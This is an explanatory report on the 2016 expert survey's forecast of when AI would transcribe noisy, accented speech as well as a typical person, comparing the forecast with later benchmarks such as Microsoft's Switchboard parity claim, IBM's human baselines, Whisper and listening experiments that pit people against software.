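# The 2016 expert survey forecast that AI would transcribe speech as well as humans

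## What the 2016 survey asked and what it forecast

In May and June 2016, a small team asked several hundred machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 different tasks. One task was to transcribe speech in varied accents, in a noisy place, as well as an ordinary person can. Software that turns recorded speech into text is called automatic speech recognition (ASR). The researchers' pooled forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would reach this level within 7.8 years, by spring 2024.

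Engineers usually score ASR by its word error rate (WER). They compare the software's output with a reference transcript, meaning one they treat as correct, and count the substitutions (a wrong word in place of the right one), the deletions (a word left out) and the insertions (a word added). Then:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words in the reference transcript

Suppose a station announcer says "the train to Leeds leaves at nine from platform two", which is ten words, and the software writes "the train to leads leaves at five from the platform two". Two words are wrong and one is extra, so the word error rate (WER) is 3/10, or 30%. Each error adds ten percentage points, even though writing "five" for "nine" could make a passenger four hours early and writing "leads" for "Leeds" is a minor mistake. Because added words count as errors but don't lengthen the reference,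 a very bad transcript can score above 100%. Researchers can score a person's transcript the same way, and most comparisons between humans and machines use this method. The survey question does not include an error rate.

### Who answered

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a Berkeley research project on the future of AI, ran the survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. They wrote to researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reports that 352 people replied, 21% of the 1,634 contacted. The team left the survey's content out of the invitation so that people with strong views about the future of AI would not be especially likely to respond.

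The people who replied were on average 8.6 years into their research careers, compared with 11.1 for those who didn't, and had fewer citations. These differences probably matter little, because neither seniority nor citations predicted how people answered the survey's main question, about human-level AI.

A bigger limitation of the transcription forecast is that respondents were not chosen for their knowledge of speech recognition. Each person received four of the 32 tasks at random, so a computer vision researcher was as likely to get the transcription question as someone who built speech recognisers. The question received 33 answers.

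### The wording of the task

The full questions appear in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The transcription task is a single sentence describing a system that can transcribe speech in a variety of accents and a noisy environment "as well as a typical human can". Respondents saw no test recordings and got no guidance on which accents or how much noise to assume. They had to decide for themselves whether the typical human could replay the recording and whether that person grew up with the accents.

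Respondents were told that a task is "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could, if it chose, build a system for it in under a year. The forecast is therefore about what labs could do, which makes it hard to grade from the outside. A working system proves that the task was feasible, but a task can be feasible before anyone has built a system for it. If the task became feasible in spring 2024, a lab that started work then might have no working system until early 2025.

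The phrase "typical human" also needs care. The table of task descriptions in the 2018 paper uses those words, but the caption of the timeline chart describes every milestone as matching or beating human experts or professionals. The table is probably the better guide, because respondents answered the question and the caption came later. The caption is also wrong about other tasks on the same chart. The standard for translation is a person who is fluent in both languages "but unskilled at translation", and the standard for laundry is the median employee of a clothing store. Other questions in the survey do set an expert standard, such as professional game testers or a recording that would fool an expert listener. The people who wrote the questions chose a standard for each task, and for transcription they chose an ordinary person.

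This matters for the rest of the report because Microsoft used professional transcribers as its benchmark when it claimed human parity in 2016, four months after the survey closed. It also matters because people who have since graded the survey disagree about whether AI has done the task.

### Two forms of the question, two answers

Half the respondents got a fixed-probabilities framing: in how many years will the task have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible? The other half got a fixed-years framing: how likely is the task to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years? (The paper gives the middle figure as 25 years, but the published question and results both have 20.) For transcription the results were these:

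| Form of the question | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities (medians) | 10% in 5 years (2021), 50% in 10 years (2026), 90% in 20 years (2036) |
| Fixed years (medians) | 65% within 10 years (2026), 95% within 20 (2036), 99% within 50 (2066) |
| Both forms, pooled | 50% at 7.8 years (spring 2024) |

In principle, the two framings sample the same curve of rising probability at different points, but people usually give more cautious forecasts in the fixed-years form. When the survey asked about machines that beat human workers at every task, the median answer for when the odds would be even was 40 years, but the median probability given for 40 years was 30%. AI Impacts found the same difference in most of the narrow tasks.

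For transcription, the difference went the other way. The fixed-probabilities group's median put a 50% chance at ten years, while the fixed-years group's median gave a 65% chance by then. This was unusual. The fixed-probabilities median was exactly ten years for 15 tasks, and if the two groups had agreed, the fixed-years group would have given each of these tasks 50%. It gave seven of them less than 50%, five exactly 50%, and only three more than 50%: assembling Lego sets (57.5%), faking a new Taylor Swift song (60%) and transcription (65%). There may be no deep reason for the gap. The 33 answers were split between two forms, so each median rests on perhaps 16 or 17 people, and a few unusually optimistic ones could produce the difference.

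It is also a little suspicious that 15 of the 32 tasks, from bipedal running to Python programming, were all forecast to take exactly ten years. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay on these surveys, Scott Alexander suspects that many respondents had no worked-out view and chose a number of years that sounded right for how hard the problem seemed. If so, the "2026" that people quote from this survey partly reflects a preference for round numbers.

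Still, transcription looked easy to these researchers by almost any reading of the data. In the fixed-years group, only Angry Birds, Starcraft and poker had a higher chance of being achieved within ten years, and no task had a higher chance within twenty. On the pooled dates, transcription is the ninth soonest of the 32 tasks. Grace (2017) counted the tasks that the median respondent gave at least an even chance of being achieved within ten years. There were 28 under one framing and 16 under the other, and both counts include transcription. She also warned that answers that vary this much with the framing are "not super reliable", though better than nothing.

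### How 33 answers became one date

The pooled figure of 7.8 years is earlier than the ten-year median because AI Impacts turned each person's three answers into a full curve and then averaged the curves, rather than taking the middle answer from a list.

For the individual curves they used the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. Its cumulative form starts at zero and climbs towards 100%, and two numbers control it: the shape, which governs how the climb bends, and the scale, in years, which stretches it out. When the shape is 3 and the scale is θ, the probability that the task is feasible by year t is:

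F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/θ) × [1 + t/θ + (t/θ)²/2]

A respondent whose answers matched the fixed-probabilities medians would give probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% at 5, 10 and 20 years. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't pass exactly through all three points, and the researchers looked for the curve with the smallest total squared error. A curve with a shape of 3 and a scale of 3.74 years comes close, giving about 15% at 5 years, 50% at 10 and 90% at 20.

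The paper then averages all the respondents' probabilities at each year and calls the year in which this average reaches 50% the "median". This can differ from the median of respondents' own even-odds dates. For example, if three respondents put even odds at 3, 10 and 12 years, each with a curve of shape 3, the middle answer is 10. But by 7.4 years their curves have reached 96%, 32% and 23%, which average to about 50%, so the pooled date is 7.4 years. If the answers are instead 8, 10 and 40, the middle answer is still 10, but the pooled date is about 12.6 years. Respondents far from the middle shift the average towards their own answers, by an amount that depends on how sure they are.

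The framing matters here too, because the pool combines answers from both framings. A gamma curve with shape 3 and scale 3 years gives roughly 65% at 10 years, 96% at 20 and nearly 100% at 50, very close to the fixed-years medians, and it crosses 50% at 8 years. The fixed-years answers alone therefore give a date of 2024, and the fixed-probabilities answers give 2026. The pooled 7.8 years is slightly earlier than either, which suggests that some of the 33 respondents were confident in early dates and made the average earlier.

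The digit after the decimal point is not meaningful, because each of the 33 people supplies 3% of the average. The 5-10-20 curve above rises between six and seven percentage points a year at its midpoint. If the pooled curve is similarly steep, replacing one very early respondent with one very late one would shift the date by about half a year.

Other ways of pooling are just as defensible. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022) fitted gamma curves in the same way but then took the median shape and the median scale across respondents, partly because outliers distort medians less. Both imaginary trios above would then pool to ten years. When they applied this method to the 2016 answers on human-level AI, the even-odds date was 2058 instead of 2061.

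### How later panels answered

Zhang and her colleagues surveyed a similar group of machine learning researchers in late 2019, but they reworded or altered many of the questions. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that much of the 2019 data is therefore not directly comparable with the rest of the series, since wording had strongly affected people's answers before.

AI Impacts ran its own repeat of the survey in the summer of 2022, with the transcription task worded identically, and received 738 responses, a 17% response rate. Alexander lists the median forecasts as 2026 in the first survey and 2027 in the second. His label for the task leaves out the background noise, but respondents saw the full wording. The forecast appears steady, since the expected date moved back only one year in six years, compared with a median of three years across all 32 tasks.

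The steadiness is less impressive when compared with the rest of Alexander's table. In 2022 the median for 16 of the 32 tasks was exactly 2027, five years out. One of these was poker, although the program Pluribus had beaten top professionals in 2019 and all three of the judges he mentions accepted that as meeting the milestone. The organisers had kept every old task on the list, including ones already achieved, and few people answered "zero years". A respondent who thought that transcription had already been achieved might well have named a date a few years off, as the poker respondents did. So the 2027 median is poor evidence that the researchers of 2022 had examined the speech recognisers of the day and judged that they fell short of the milestone.

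The third round, in October 2023, was much larger, with 2,778 respondents and around 250 estimates per task. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues plot the pooled date for transcription on a chart but don't print the number. The chart orders milestones from soonest to latest, and transcription comes seventh, ahead of building a payment website and fine-tuning a language model. Respondents' pooled forecasts gave both of those at least even odds by 2028, so the pooled date for transcription can be no later than that.

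They also tested whether opinion had changed since 2022. Among people who got the fixed-probabilities form, the average predicted wait until AI had a 50% chance of matching humans at transcription, after trimming extreme answers, was 2.7 years shorter than a year earlier (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.4 years). Because a year had passed between the surveys, the expected date moved about 1.7 years earlier. The shift was clearer than for most tasks on the list. For writing a high-school history essay, for instance, the interval includes no change, even though ChatGPT had come out between the two surveys.

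## Tests against professional transcribers: Switchboard in 2016 and Whisper in 2022

In October 2016 Microsoft claimed human parity because its speech recogniser made no more errors than professional transcribers on one well-known set of phone calls. Six years later OpenAI compared Whisper, a more general system, with professional transcription services on a wider mix of recordings and found it slightly less accurate.

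### The phone calls and the people who transcribed them

Microsoft used a test set that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) assembled in 2000. Half of it comes from Switchboard, a collection of calls in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and half from CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. Each half has 20 conversations and a little over 21,000 words, and the whole set lasts under four hours.

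Engineers had worked on Switchboard calls for two decades. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) gives word error rates of 43% for a good recogniser in 1995, 19.3% for the University of Cambridge's in 2000 and 8.0% for IBM's own. The figure usually cited for humans was 4%. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) could trace it only to a reference to a "personal communication", so they measured human performance themselves.

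Microsoft already paid an outside company to transcribe dozens of hours of speech at a time. One week the researchers included the NIST calls in the batch without mentioning it. One transcriber typed each clip from scratch, and a second listened and corrected the result. They heard the same clips as the software, each a sentence or fragment from one side of a call. They therefore didn't have to separate two voices, but they also couldn't use the other side of the conversation to work out an unclear word.

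The researchers then tidied the human transcripts, so that differences in spelling and convention would not count as errors, and scored both sets of transcripts with NIST's tools. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, admit that they did the tidying partly by trial and error, which favoured the humans.

### How the system worked

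Microsoft's recogniser had two main parts. An acoustic model took measurements of the sound every hundredth of a second and estimated which speech sound each one belonged to. A language model estimated how likely a string of words was, so the system could choose "nine from platform two" over "nine from platform too".

The researchers trained several acoustic models on about 2,000 hours of phone calls. Some were convolutional networks, a design from image recognition, which looked for local patterns in a chart of pitch against time. Others were long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which processed the sequence step by step, both forwards and backwards, and carried information along it. The system used each acoustic model to produce up to 500 candidate transcripts of a clip. Language models rescored these candidates, and the system then aligned the candidates from the different acoustic models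 and took a weighted vote on each word.

Individual acoustic models, used with all the language models, had error rates between 6.4% and 7.7% on Switchboard, and none of them matched the transcribers. Combining the models by vote gave a lower error rate than any single model because the networks made somewhat different mistakes.

### A tie, with different mistakes

In October 2016, the system and the professional transcribers both had error rates of 5.9% on Switchboard, though the system made "about a dozen fewer errors", out of roughly 1,260 each. On CallHome, the system's error rate was 11.1% and the transcribers' was 11.3%. By February 2017, when Xiong and colleagues revised the report, they had improved the system to 5.8% on Switchboard, the figure people usually quote, and 11.0% on CallHome. They wrote that it "edges past the human benchmark", but Stolcke and Droppo found no statistically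 significant difference between the system and the transcribers.

The transcribers and the software made different kinds of errors, which can't be seen in the totals. On CallHome, the transcribers left out 6.5% of the words and got 4.1% wrong, while the software left out 3.3% and got 6.5% wrong. The difference was similar but smaller on Switchboard. The word the transcribers left out most often was "I". Xiong and colleagues suggest that transcribers may avoid writing down what they are unsure of, or may be working fast.

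The software's most common mistake was to write an acknowledgement such as "uh-huh" where the speaker had hesitated with "uh" or "um". It did this 45 times on CallHome, compared with five times for the human transcribers. These errors add only about 0.2 percentage points to the error rate, though people say "uh" to keep their turn in a conversation and "uh-huh" to let the other person carry on.

*Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription* (Mansfield, Ng and colleagues, 2021) sorted the errors in the same transcripts by type of word. On CallHome, the software was 80% more likely than the humans to make an error on a content word, such as a noun or main verb. The humans missed more than 13% of the conversational words, such as "uh-huh". Someone who only wanted to know what the callers had said would probably prefer the human transcript, even though its overall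 error rate was no better.

Still, the human and machine transcripts were hard to tell apart. In a game Stolcke and Droppo ran at a speech conference in 2017, visitors saw the correct text beside one transcript of each kind and guessed which was which. They guessed right in 188 of 353 attempts, or 53%, which is not significantly better than chance. They judged from the text alone because the audio playback didn't work.

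### How good are humans at this?

IBM, which had its own recogniser, thought that an error rate of 5.9% looked high for professionals. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017), it hired three transcribers with good records, taught them the conventions of the reference transcripts and had a fourth, senior transcriber check their work. The first three listened to the audio three or four times, and the checker listened once or twice more. After checking, the best of the three had error rates of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. These figures come from one person's transcripts, corrected by the checker, though people often describe them as the result of a team effort. IBM picked that person after seeing the scores, so the figures slightly overstate how accurate professionals are.

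| Transcriber or system | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers, 2016 | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, October 2016 | 5.9% | 11.1% |
| Microsoft's system, February 2017 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's three transcribers before checking, 2017 | 5.3% to 6.1% | 6.9% to 8.7% |
| IBM's best transcriber after checking, 2017 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, March 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
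| Microsoft's system, August 2017 | 5.1% | not reported |
| IBM's system, 2021 | 4.3% | 6.8% |

On Switchboard, the new human figures weakened Microsoft's claim only slightly, since one of IBM's transcribers had an error rate of 6.1% before checking. On CallHome, even the least accurate of IBM's unchecked transcripts had far fewer errors than either company's software, and Saon and colleagues called parity there "a distant dream". IBM's transcribers probably did better than Microsoft's because they could listen to the whole conversation and get used to the speakers and their subject, while Microsoft's heard isolated clips. An ordinary listener would normally have that context too, so on this point IBM's test is closer to the survey question.

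Saon and colleagues also pointed out that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appear in the data used to train the recognisers. Stolcke and Droppo checked whether this had helped their system. Its average error rate was higher for the four new speakers than for the rest (7.5% against 5.9%), but the human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the speakers, showed almost the same gap (7.7% against 6.0%). The four new speakers were probably just harder to understand, although four is too small a sample to be sure.

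In August 2017 Microsoft matched the 5.1%. In *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017) added more networks and a language model that used the earlier part of the conversation, which IBM's transcribers could also use. They tested the system only on Switchboard, so the CallHome gap remained. In *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*, Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury (2021) reported 4.3% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome, the latter equal to IBM's best transcriber. They had tuned some of the system's settings on the same calls, which probably helped a little.

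Microsoft replied to IBM that there is no single human error rate, because more listening and checking will always lower it. Stolcke and Droppo ask "where to draw the line on human effort". The Linguistic Data Consortium, which publishes speech collections for research, had found that careful transcribers disagreed on 4.1% to 4.5% of words in similar calls, compared with 9.6% for quick transcription. Microsoft had deliberately measured ordinary commercial transcription.

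The journal version of the paper, *Towards Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2017), is more qualified than the first version. Its title replaces "Achieving" with "Towards". The abstract changes "the human error rate" to "a human error rate" for "commercial bulk transcription", and a new passage describes the result as one point on a continuum of effort. The original conclusion reported performance on par with humans on the NIST task as a whole, while the new one limits the claim to conversations between strangers and to systems with enough training data of the same kind.

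The effort objection is weaker when applied to the survey's milestone, which concerned a typical human. The software had not matched the most careful professionals, but someone with no training who listened once would probably make more errors than Microsoft's transcribers, who had a second person correcting their work. None of these teams tested untrained listeners.

### Mistakes in the reference transcripts

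All these figures count disagreements with a reference transcript that people wrote, which can itself contain mistakes. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022), Faria, Janin and colleagues had a professional linguist correct the Switchboard references. Most of the corrections reversed the changes made by a script that had expanded every contraction, turning "I'm" into "I am" whatever the speaker had said. In their test, IBM's 2021 system had an error rate of about 4.6% with the original files, 2.7% with the corrected references, and 2.3% after further changes to the scoring rules. The corrections alone lowered the error rate by more than twice the gap between Microsoft's and IBM's figures for human transcribers.

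Faria and colleagues also bought human transcripts and scored them under the new rules. The two services that labelled the speakers had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8%. IBM's research system had a much lower error rate than either, though it was helped somewhat by having the audio already cut into clips. Microsoft's commercial product had an error rate of 4.5% and cost about three cents a minute, compared with $1.25 or more for the two human services. One of the human services also sold a cheaper "first draft", which had an error rate of about 13%. Most of those errors were missing words, but some came from the difficulty of scoring a transcript without speaker labels.

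The ranking changes if omitted words don't count as errors. About 36 of every thousand words that Microsoft's product wrote were wrong, compared with 25 to 28 for the four human transcripts and 19 for IBM's research system. By that measure, commercial software was still less accurate than people in early 2022, but the best research system was already more accurate.

The way transcripts are cleaned before scoring also affects the error rates. Mansfield and colleagues could not reproduce Microsoft's original error rates from its own transcripts, because the published account of the cleaning lacked detail. With their version of the cleaning, the error rates were 7.0% for humans and 6.9% for software on Switchboard, and 14.0% and 12.9% on CallHome. Humans and software still tie on Switchboard, but a claim based on a tenth of a percentage point shouldn't carry much weight when the cleaning method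 can move both scores by a whole point.

### What the calls left out

In *Is AI at Human Parity Yet?*, a column for the magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Ian Beaver (2022) argues that parity on one test set had led people to expect parity everywhere. He collects error rates from other recordings: 10% to 14% on YouTube clips, 14% to 18% on podcasts with native speakers, and an average of 32% to 59% for non-native speakers across cloud services. These figures show that the software of the time was much less reliable outside the benchmark. Beaver gives no human scores for the same recordings, some of which people also find hard, so the gap between software and people can't be measured from these figures.

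As Beaver acknowledges, Microsoft's researchers had said much the same in their talks. The company was less careful in its publicity. Its October 2016 announcement begins by describing software that recognises the words in a conversation "as well as a person does". Further down, it lists noisy places such as parties and motorways, and voices of every age and accent, as work still to do. A year later Microsoft again named accented speech and noisy rooms with distant microphones among the unsolved problems.

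Those are the two conditions the survey question specified. According to Mansfield and colleagues, the callers were native English speakers from various parts of the United States, and the recordings are not noisy. The calls therefore included some regional accents but no foreign ones, and were hard to transcribe mainly because people talk carelessly on the phone. The transcribers were professionals, which made the human standard stricter than the survey's, although Microsoft's had no context, which made their performance easier to match. Microsoft's result is good evidence that AI could transcribe clear American phone calls as well as professionals by 2016 or 2017, but it doesn't show whether AI could handle foreign accents or noise.

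### Whisper

The recognisers in the Switchboard contest were trained on thousands of hours of calls much like the test calls. To handle varied accents and noise, a system must cope with recordings unlike those it was trained on, and OpenAI designed Whisper to do this.

OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, about 340 times as much as Microsoft had used. The audio came with transcripts that were already online, many of them imperfect. Engineers call this approach weak supervision, because it accepts some errors in the training data in order to use far more data. OpenAI filtered out transcripts that looked like the output of other speech recognisers, so that Whisper would not learn to imitate them. Whisper is a single network with two parts, an encoder that turns up to 30 seconds of sound into a numerical summary and a decoder that writes the text piece by piece,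 using the summary and the text so far.

The variety of the audio probably mattered as much as the amount. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a survey of the field, attributes Whisper's resistance to background noise, accents and different speaking styles to this variety. A network trained only on audiobooks can do well by relying on features they all share, such as a quiet room and a careful reader, but that doesn't work on a collection that also includes phone calls, lectures and street interviews.

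OpenAI's own comparison supports this. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), the paper that introduced Whisper, compares it with a model trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. Both had an error rate of 2.7% on LibriSpeech, although Whisper had not trained on it. On 13 other test sets, Whisper made 55% fewer errors on average. On the NIST calls, however, its error rates were 13.8% for Switchboard and 17.6% for CallHome, much higher than those of the specialised systems of 2017. Part of the gap may come from different transcription conventions, since web captions often drop the repetitions and false starts that the Switchboard references keep.

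To test how well Whisper handled noise, OpenAI added white noise or the chatter of a crowded pub to LibriSpeech recordings and compared Whisper with 14 other models, all of which had trained on LibriSpeech. Many of them beat Whisper when the noise was faint. As the pub noise grew louder, they all got worse faster than Whisper did, and Whisper beat them all once the speech had less than ten times the power of the noise. The test included no human transcribers, so it doesn't show whether Whisper handled noise as well as a person.

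In a separate comparison, OpenAI chose 25 recordings, including broadcasts, phone and internet calls, and meetings, and sent them to five professional transcription services. Four relied entirely on humans, and their error rates were a fraction of a percentage point lower than Whisper's. The fifth used humans assisted by software, and its error rate was 1.15 percentage points lower than Whisper's. OpenAI's researchers concluded that Whisper's English transcription was "very close to human-level accuracy".

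That description is fair. Whisper was slightly behind, but only by a fraction of a percentage point, and with just 25 recordings the result could easily have gone the other way. The services were professional, so Whisper may well have matched or beaten a typical person on these recordings. But OpenAI did not choose the recordings to cover a range of accents or noise levels, and Whisper could have done much worse than the professionals on the difficult ones without the average showing it.

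In March 2025 OpenAI released newer transcription models based on GPT-4o and reported lower error rates for them than for Whisper.

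## Listening experiments with noise and accents, and errors in everyday recordings

The survey question covered speech with varied accents and background noise, so the closest evidence comes from experiments where people and software transcribe the same difficult recordings. In December 2015, a few months before the survey, people were clearly better. By 2024, OpenAI's Whisper had matched or beaten human listeners in two laboratory tests with noise. Software still transcribes poorly when several people talk at a distance from the microphone, although people also do badly on some of those recordings.

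### Baidu's test in 2015

*Deep Speech 2* (2015) describes a speech recogniser that researchers at Baidu, the Chinese search company, trained on 11,940 hours of English. To measure human accuracy, they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to transcribe the same clips used to test the recogniser. The workers, who lived mostly in the United States, could replay each clip as often as they liked. The clips lasted about five seconds, and workers spent an average of 27 seconds on each. Two workers transcribed every clip, and Baidu counted only the better transcript.

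The accent test used 4,096 clear recordings of people reading aloud, divided equally among four groups of accents. For the noise test, people read 1,320 newspaper sentences on a bus, in a café, in the street and in a pedestrian area. A second version had similar noise added to clean recordings, and a third had no noise. The word error rates were:

| Recordings | Deep Speech 2 | Human workers |
|---|---|---|
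| American and Canadian accents | 7.55% | 4.85% |
| British, Irish, South African, Australian and New Zealand accents | 13.56% | 8.15% |
| Accents from non-English-speaking Europe | 17.55% | 12.76% |
| Indian accents | 22.44% | 22.15% |
| No noise | 3.34% | 3.46% |
| Real noise | 21.79% | 11.84% |
| Added noise | 45.05% | 31.33% |

The software matched the workers in quiet conditions but made 84% more errors than they did in real noise. It also made 38% to 66% more errors than the workers on three of the four accent groups.

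It also tied with them on Indian accents, but the tie probably reflects the choice of workers. Many may rarely have heard Indian English, and listeners in Delhi would probably have made far fewer errors.

Counting only the better of two transcripts makes the human score better than a typical person's. Baidu's Mandarin test shows how much teamwork can matter. Five people working together on 100 short utterances had an error rate of 4.0%, compared with 3.7% for the software. One person working alone on a sample of 250 had an error rate of 9.7%, compared with 5.7% for the software.

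A survey respondent who knew this work had good reason to be optimistic. In real noise, Baidu's previous system had an error rate of 68%, and the new one made about two-thirds fewer errors. The researchers thought a single system that was better than people in most situations was "imminently achievable".

### Whisper against listeners

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the power of speech with the power of background noise, in decibels (dB). At 0 dB the two are equal. At +10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and at −10 dB it has a tenth.

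Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, tested native speakers of British English against Whisper and Meta's wav2vec 2.0 at several signal-to-noise ratios. Some recordings had steady static, shaped to resemble the frequencies of speech, and others had pub noise. In some recordings, the speakers wore a cotton face mask. The listeners did better than every system except the largest Whisper model, large-v3, which did significantly better than the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where they tied.

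The press release for the study, AlphaGalileo's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, compares how much speech the systems were trained on. Meta trained wav2vec 2.0 on 960 hours (40 days) of English. The default Whisper model was trained on more than 75 years of speech, and the one that beat the listeners was trained on more than 500 years. Chodroff points out that people reach this level in just a few years. This large difference in learning efficiency doesn't affect the forecast, which was only about what a system could do.

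The study tested noise but not foreign accents. *Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise* (Kim, Chernyak and colleagues, 2024) tested both together, with recordings of people speaking a second language in noise. It compared four systems with human listeners, and Whisper was at least as accurate as the listeners. This experiment is the closest of these to the survey question. It came out in February 2024, just before the pooled forecast's date of spring 2024.

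*Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025), however, cites earlier research in which Whisper handled accented speech well overall but was less accurate for speakers of some first languages than others. A system can therefore match people on average across accents and still do worse than them on particular ones.

Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025) reported a less favourable result in *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*. They gave Whisper the kind of test that audiologists use to diagnose hearing loss, which finds the signal-to-noise ratio at which a listener gets half the words right. On unpredictable sentences in American English, the largest model performed like someone with mild hearing loss. In German it needed a ratio 4.9 dB higher, or about three times as much speech power for the same noise.

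In echoing rooms, the gap between Whisper and people reached at least 5.9 dB, or nearly a factor of four in power. Those tests were in German, so much of the gap may come from the language rather than the echo. Hoffner and colleagues estimate that the same model could beat people with normal hearing on American English without echo. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the mild hearing loss they measured, and it deserves less weight than the measurement.

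Arabic listeners also did slightly better than the software in *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, which tested speech at four levels from +10 dB to −10 dB. Sighted listeners understood 95% of the speech at the easiest level and 60% at the hardest. Their average rates of wrong, missing and extra words add up to 37%, compared with 41% for TurboScribe, a commercial service, and 44% for Whisper. The total was 21% for blind listeners and 84% for people with hearing loss. Whisper did worse in Arabic than in English, as might be expected, because less than a fifth of its original training data was multilingual and that part covered 96 languages.

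### Children, older adults and Flemish speakers in 2026

Huisman, Popa and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech*, compared current speech recognisers with native Dutch listeners on recordings of children, older adults and speakers of Flemish, the Dutch of northern Belgium. Google Telephony, which Google designed for phone calls, was the best system. Overall, the software was about as accurate as the listeners, and sometimes more accurate.

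Three student projects at Delft University of Technology, probably parts of the same work, give more detail. In *Comparing Human Listeners and Dutch ASR on Transcribing Child Speech*, Huisman (2026) recruited 20 people from her own social circle. Each person listened through headphones, once per sentence, to 40 sentences that children aged 7 to 11 had spoken to a machine. The listeners' error rate was 17.6%, compared with 12.8% for Google Telephony and 18.5% for a research system.

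Neither difference from the listeners was statistically significant, and with only 40 sentences, a few hard ones can change the result a lot. The two sentences people found hardest came from the same nine-year-old. Parents did no better than people without children, perhaps because knowing your own child's voice doesn't help much in understanding a stranger's child.

Allowing replays made a large difference. In a pilot test, one person had an error rate of 20.4% after hearing each clip once, then 13.7% on the same clips with up to three plays. Some of the improvement may have come from having just done the test. Still, the drop of 6.7 percentage points is larger than Google's lead over the listeners, so people might have scored close to Google if they had been allowed replays.

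In *How good are humans at recognizing Flemish speech*, part of the Flemish project, Popa let people play each clip twice, and the software still made fewer errors. But the listeners were Dutch, and people from Flanders would probably have understood the accents better. In *Human vs AI*, Weng found no significant difference between software and people on the speech of adults over 65, and both tended to have trouble with the same speakers.

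These results show that software can be less accurate for one group of speakers without being worse than a person. They don't show how well it transcribes noisy speech, because Huisman replaced any clip in which background noise obscured the child's voice.

### How the test conditions affect the result

Using native listeners usually makes the human standard harder to match. *A study on native American English speech recognition by Indian listeners* (2021) reviews earlier experiments in which non-native listeners needed a signal-to-noise ratio 2 to 6 dB higher to do as well as native ones. Their disadvantage grew as conditions got worse. A system that matches native listeners in a noisy room would therefore probably beat many people who speak English as a second language. But native listeners have less of an advantage when the speaker's accent is unfamiliar, as Baidu's result for Indian English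 suggests.

Short, unconnected sentences remove much of the context that normally helps people understand speech. Patman and Chodroff's listeners could rarely predict a word from the ones before it. In a real conversation, they would know the subject and could get used to the speaker, which probably helped IBM's transcribers in the Switchboard tests. Short clips with one speaker are also easier for the software, which doesn't have to identify who is talking or handle interruptions.

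Researchers can set the level of added noise exactly, but adding noise to a recording is not the same as recording someone in a noisy place, because people raise their voices and change how they speak when they hear noise. In Baidu's test, software and people both made more errors with added noise than with real noise. The gap between them was also wider in percentage points with added noise (13.7 against 10.0), but software made only 44% more errors than people, compared with 84% more in real noise. An experiment that uses only added noise could therefore make software look closer to human accuracy than it would be in a real café.

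### Distant microphones, overlapping voices and poor recordings

In *Automatic speech recognition and the transcription of indistinct forensic audio*, Loakes tested eight commercial systems in 2023 on 44 seconds of a band rehearsal. Four Australians were talking over one another and their instruments, some way from the phone that was recording them. Whisper did best, but it got only half of the speech right. When Loakes tried again two months later, Whisper transcribed more of the speech but also got more of it wrong. Two of the eight systems made no errors on a clear eight-second greeting.

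Loakes concludes that recordings like the rehearsal are not suitable for automatic transcription. This is sensible advice for a court, where a wrong word could help to convict someone, but the survey's standard was a typical human, and people found the rehearsal hard too. In a related experiment, 40 people transcribed a section of the same recording. The best 11 got between 50% and 62% of it right, so the other 29 got no more than about half. Whisper was probably at least as good as the typical transcriber, although both tests were short and didn't use exactly the same stretch of audio.

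Other evidence favours people. Loakes cites a 2023 review in which software had error rates of up to 50% on noisy conversations between several people far from the microphone. The review also mentions recordings that people understood well but on which software had error rates of about 15%. In a meeting, for example, someone at the table can follow the discussion without much trouble, but a microphone in the middle picks up echoes and two or three voices at once.

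Software still made many errors on real-world recordings in 2026. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) tests current systems on English recordings from 12 subject areas, with 10 to 12 hours in each. Error rates ranged by subject from 6.25% to 27.63% for Google's Chirp 3 and from 7.79% to 28.56% for Microsoft's Azure. The unweighted averages across subjects were 14.7% for Google and 16.5% for Microsoft.

These recordings include natural background noise, distant speakers and some overlapping speech. The researchers left out the hardest ones, in which noise made the speech largely unintelligible or people constantly talked over each other. The figures don't establish whether software is worse than people, because some of the remaining recordings may be hard for anyone.

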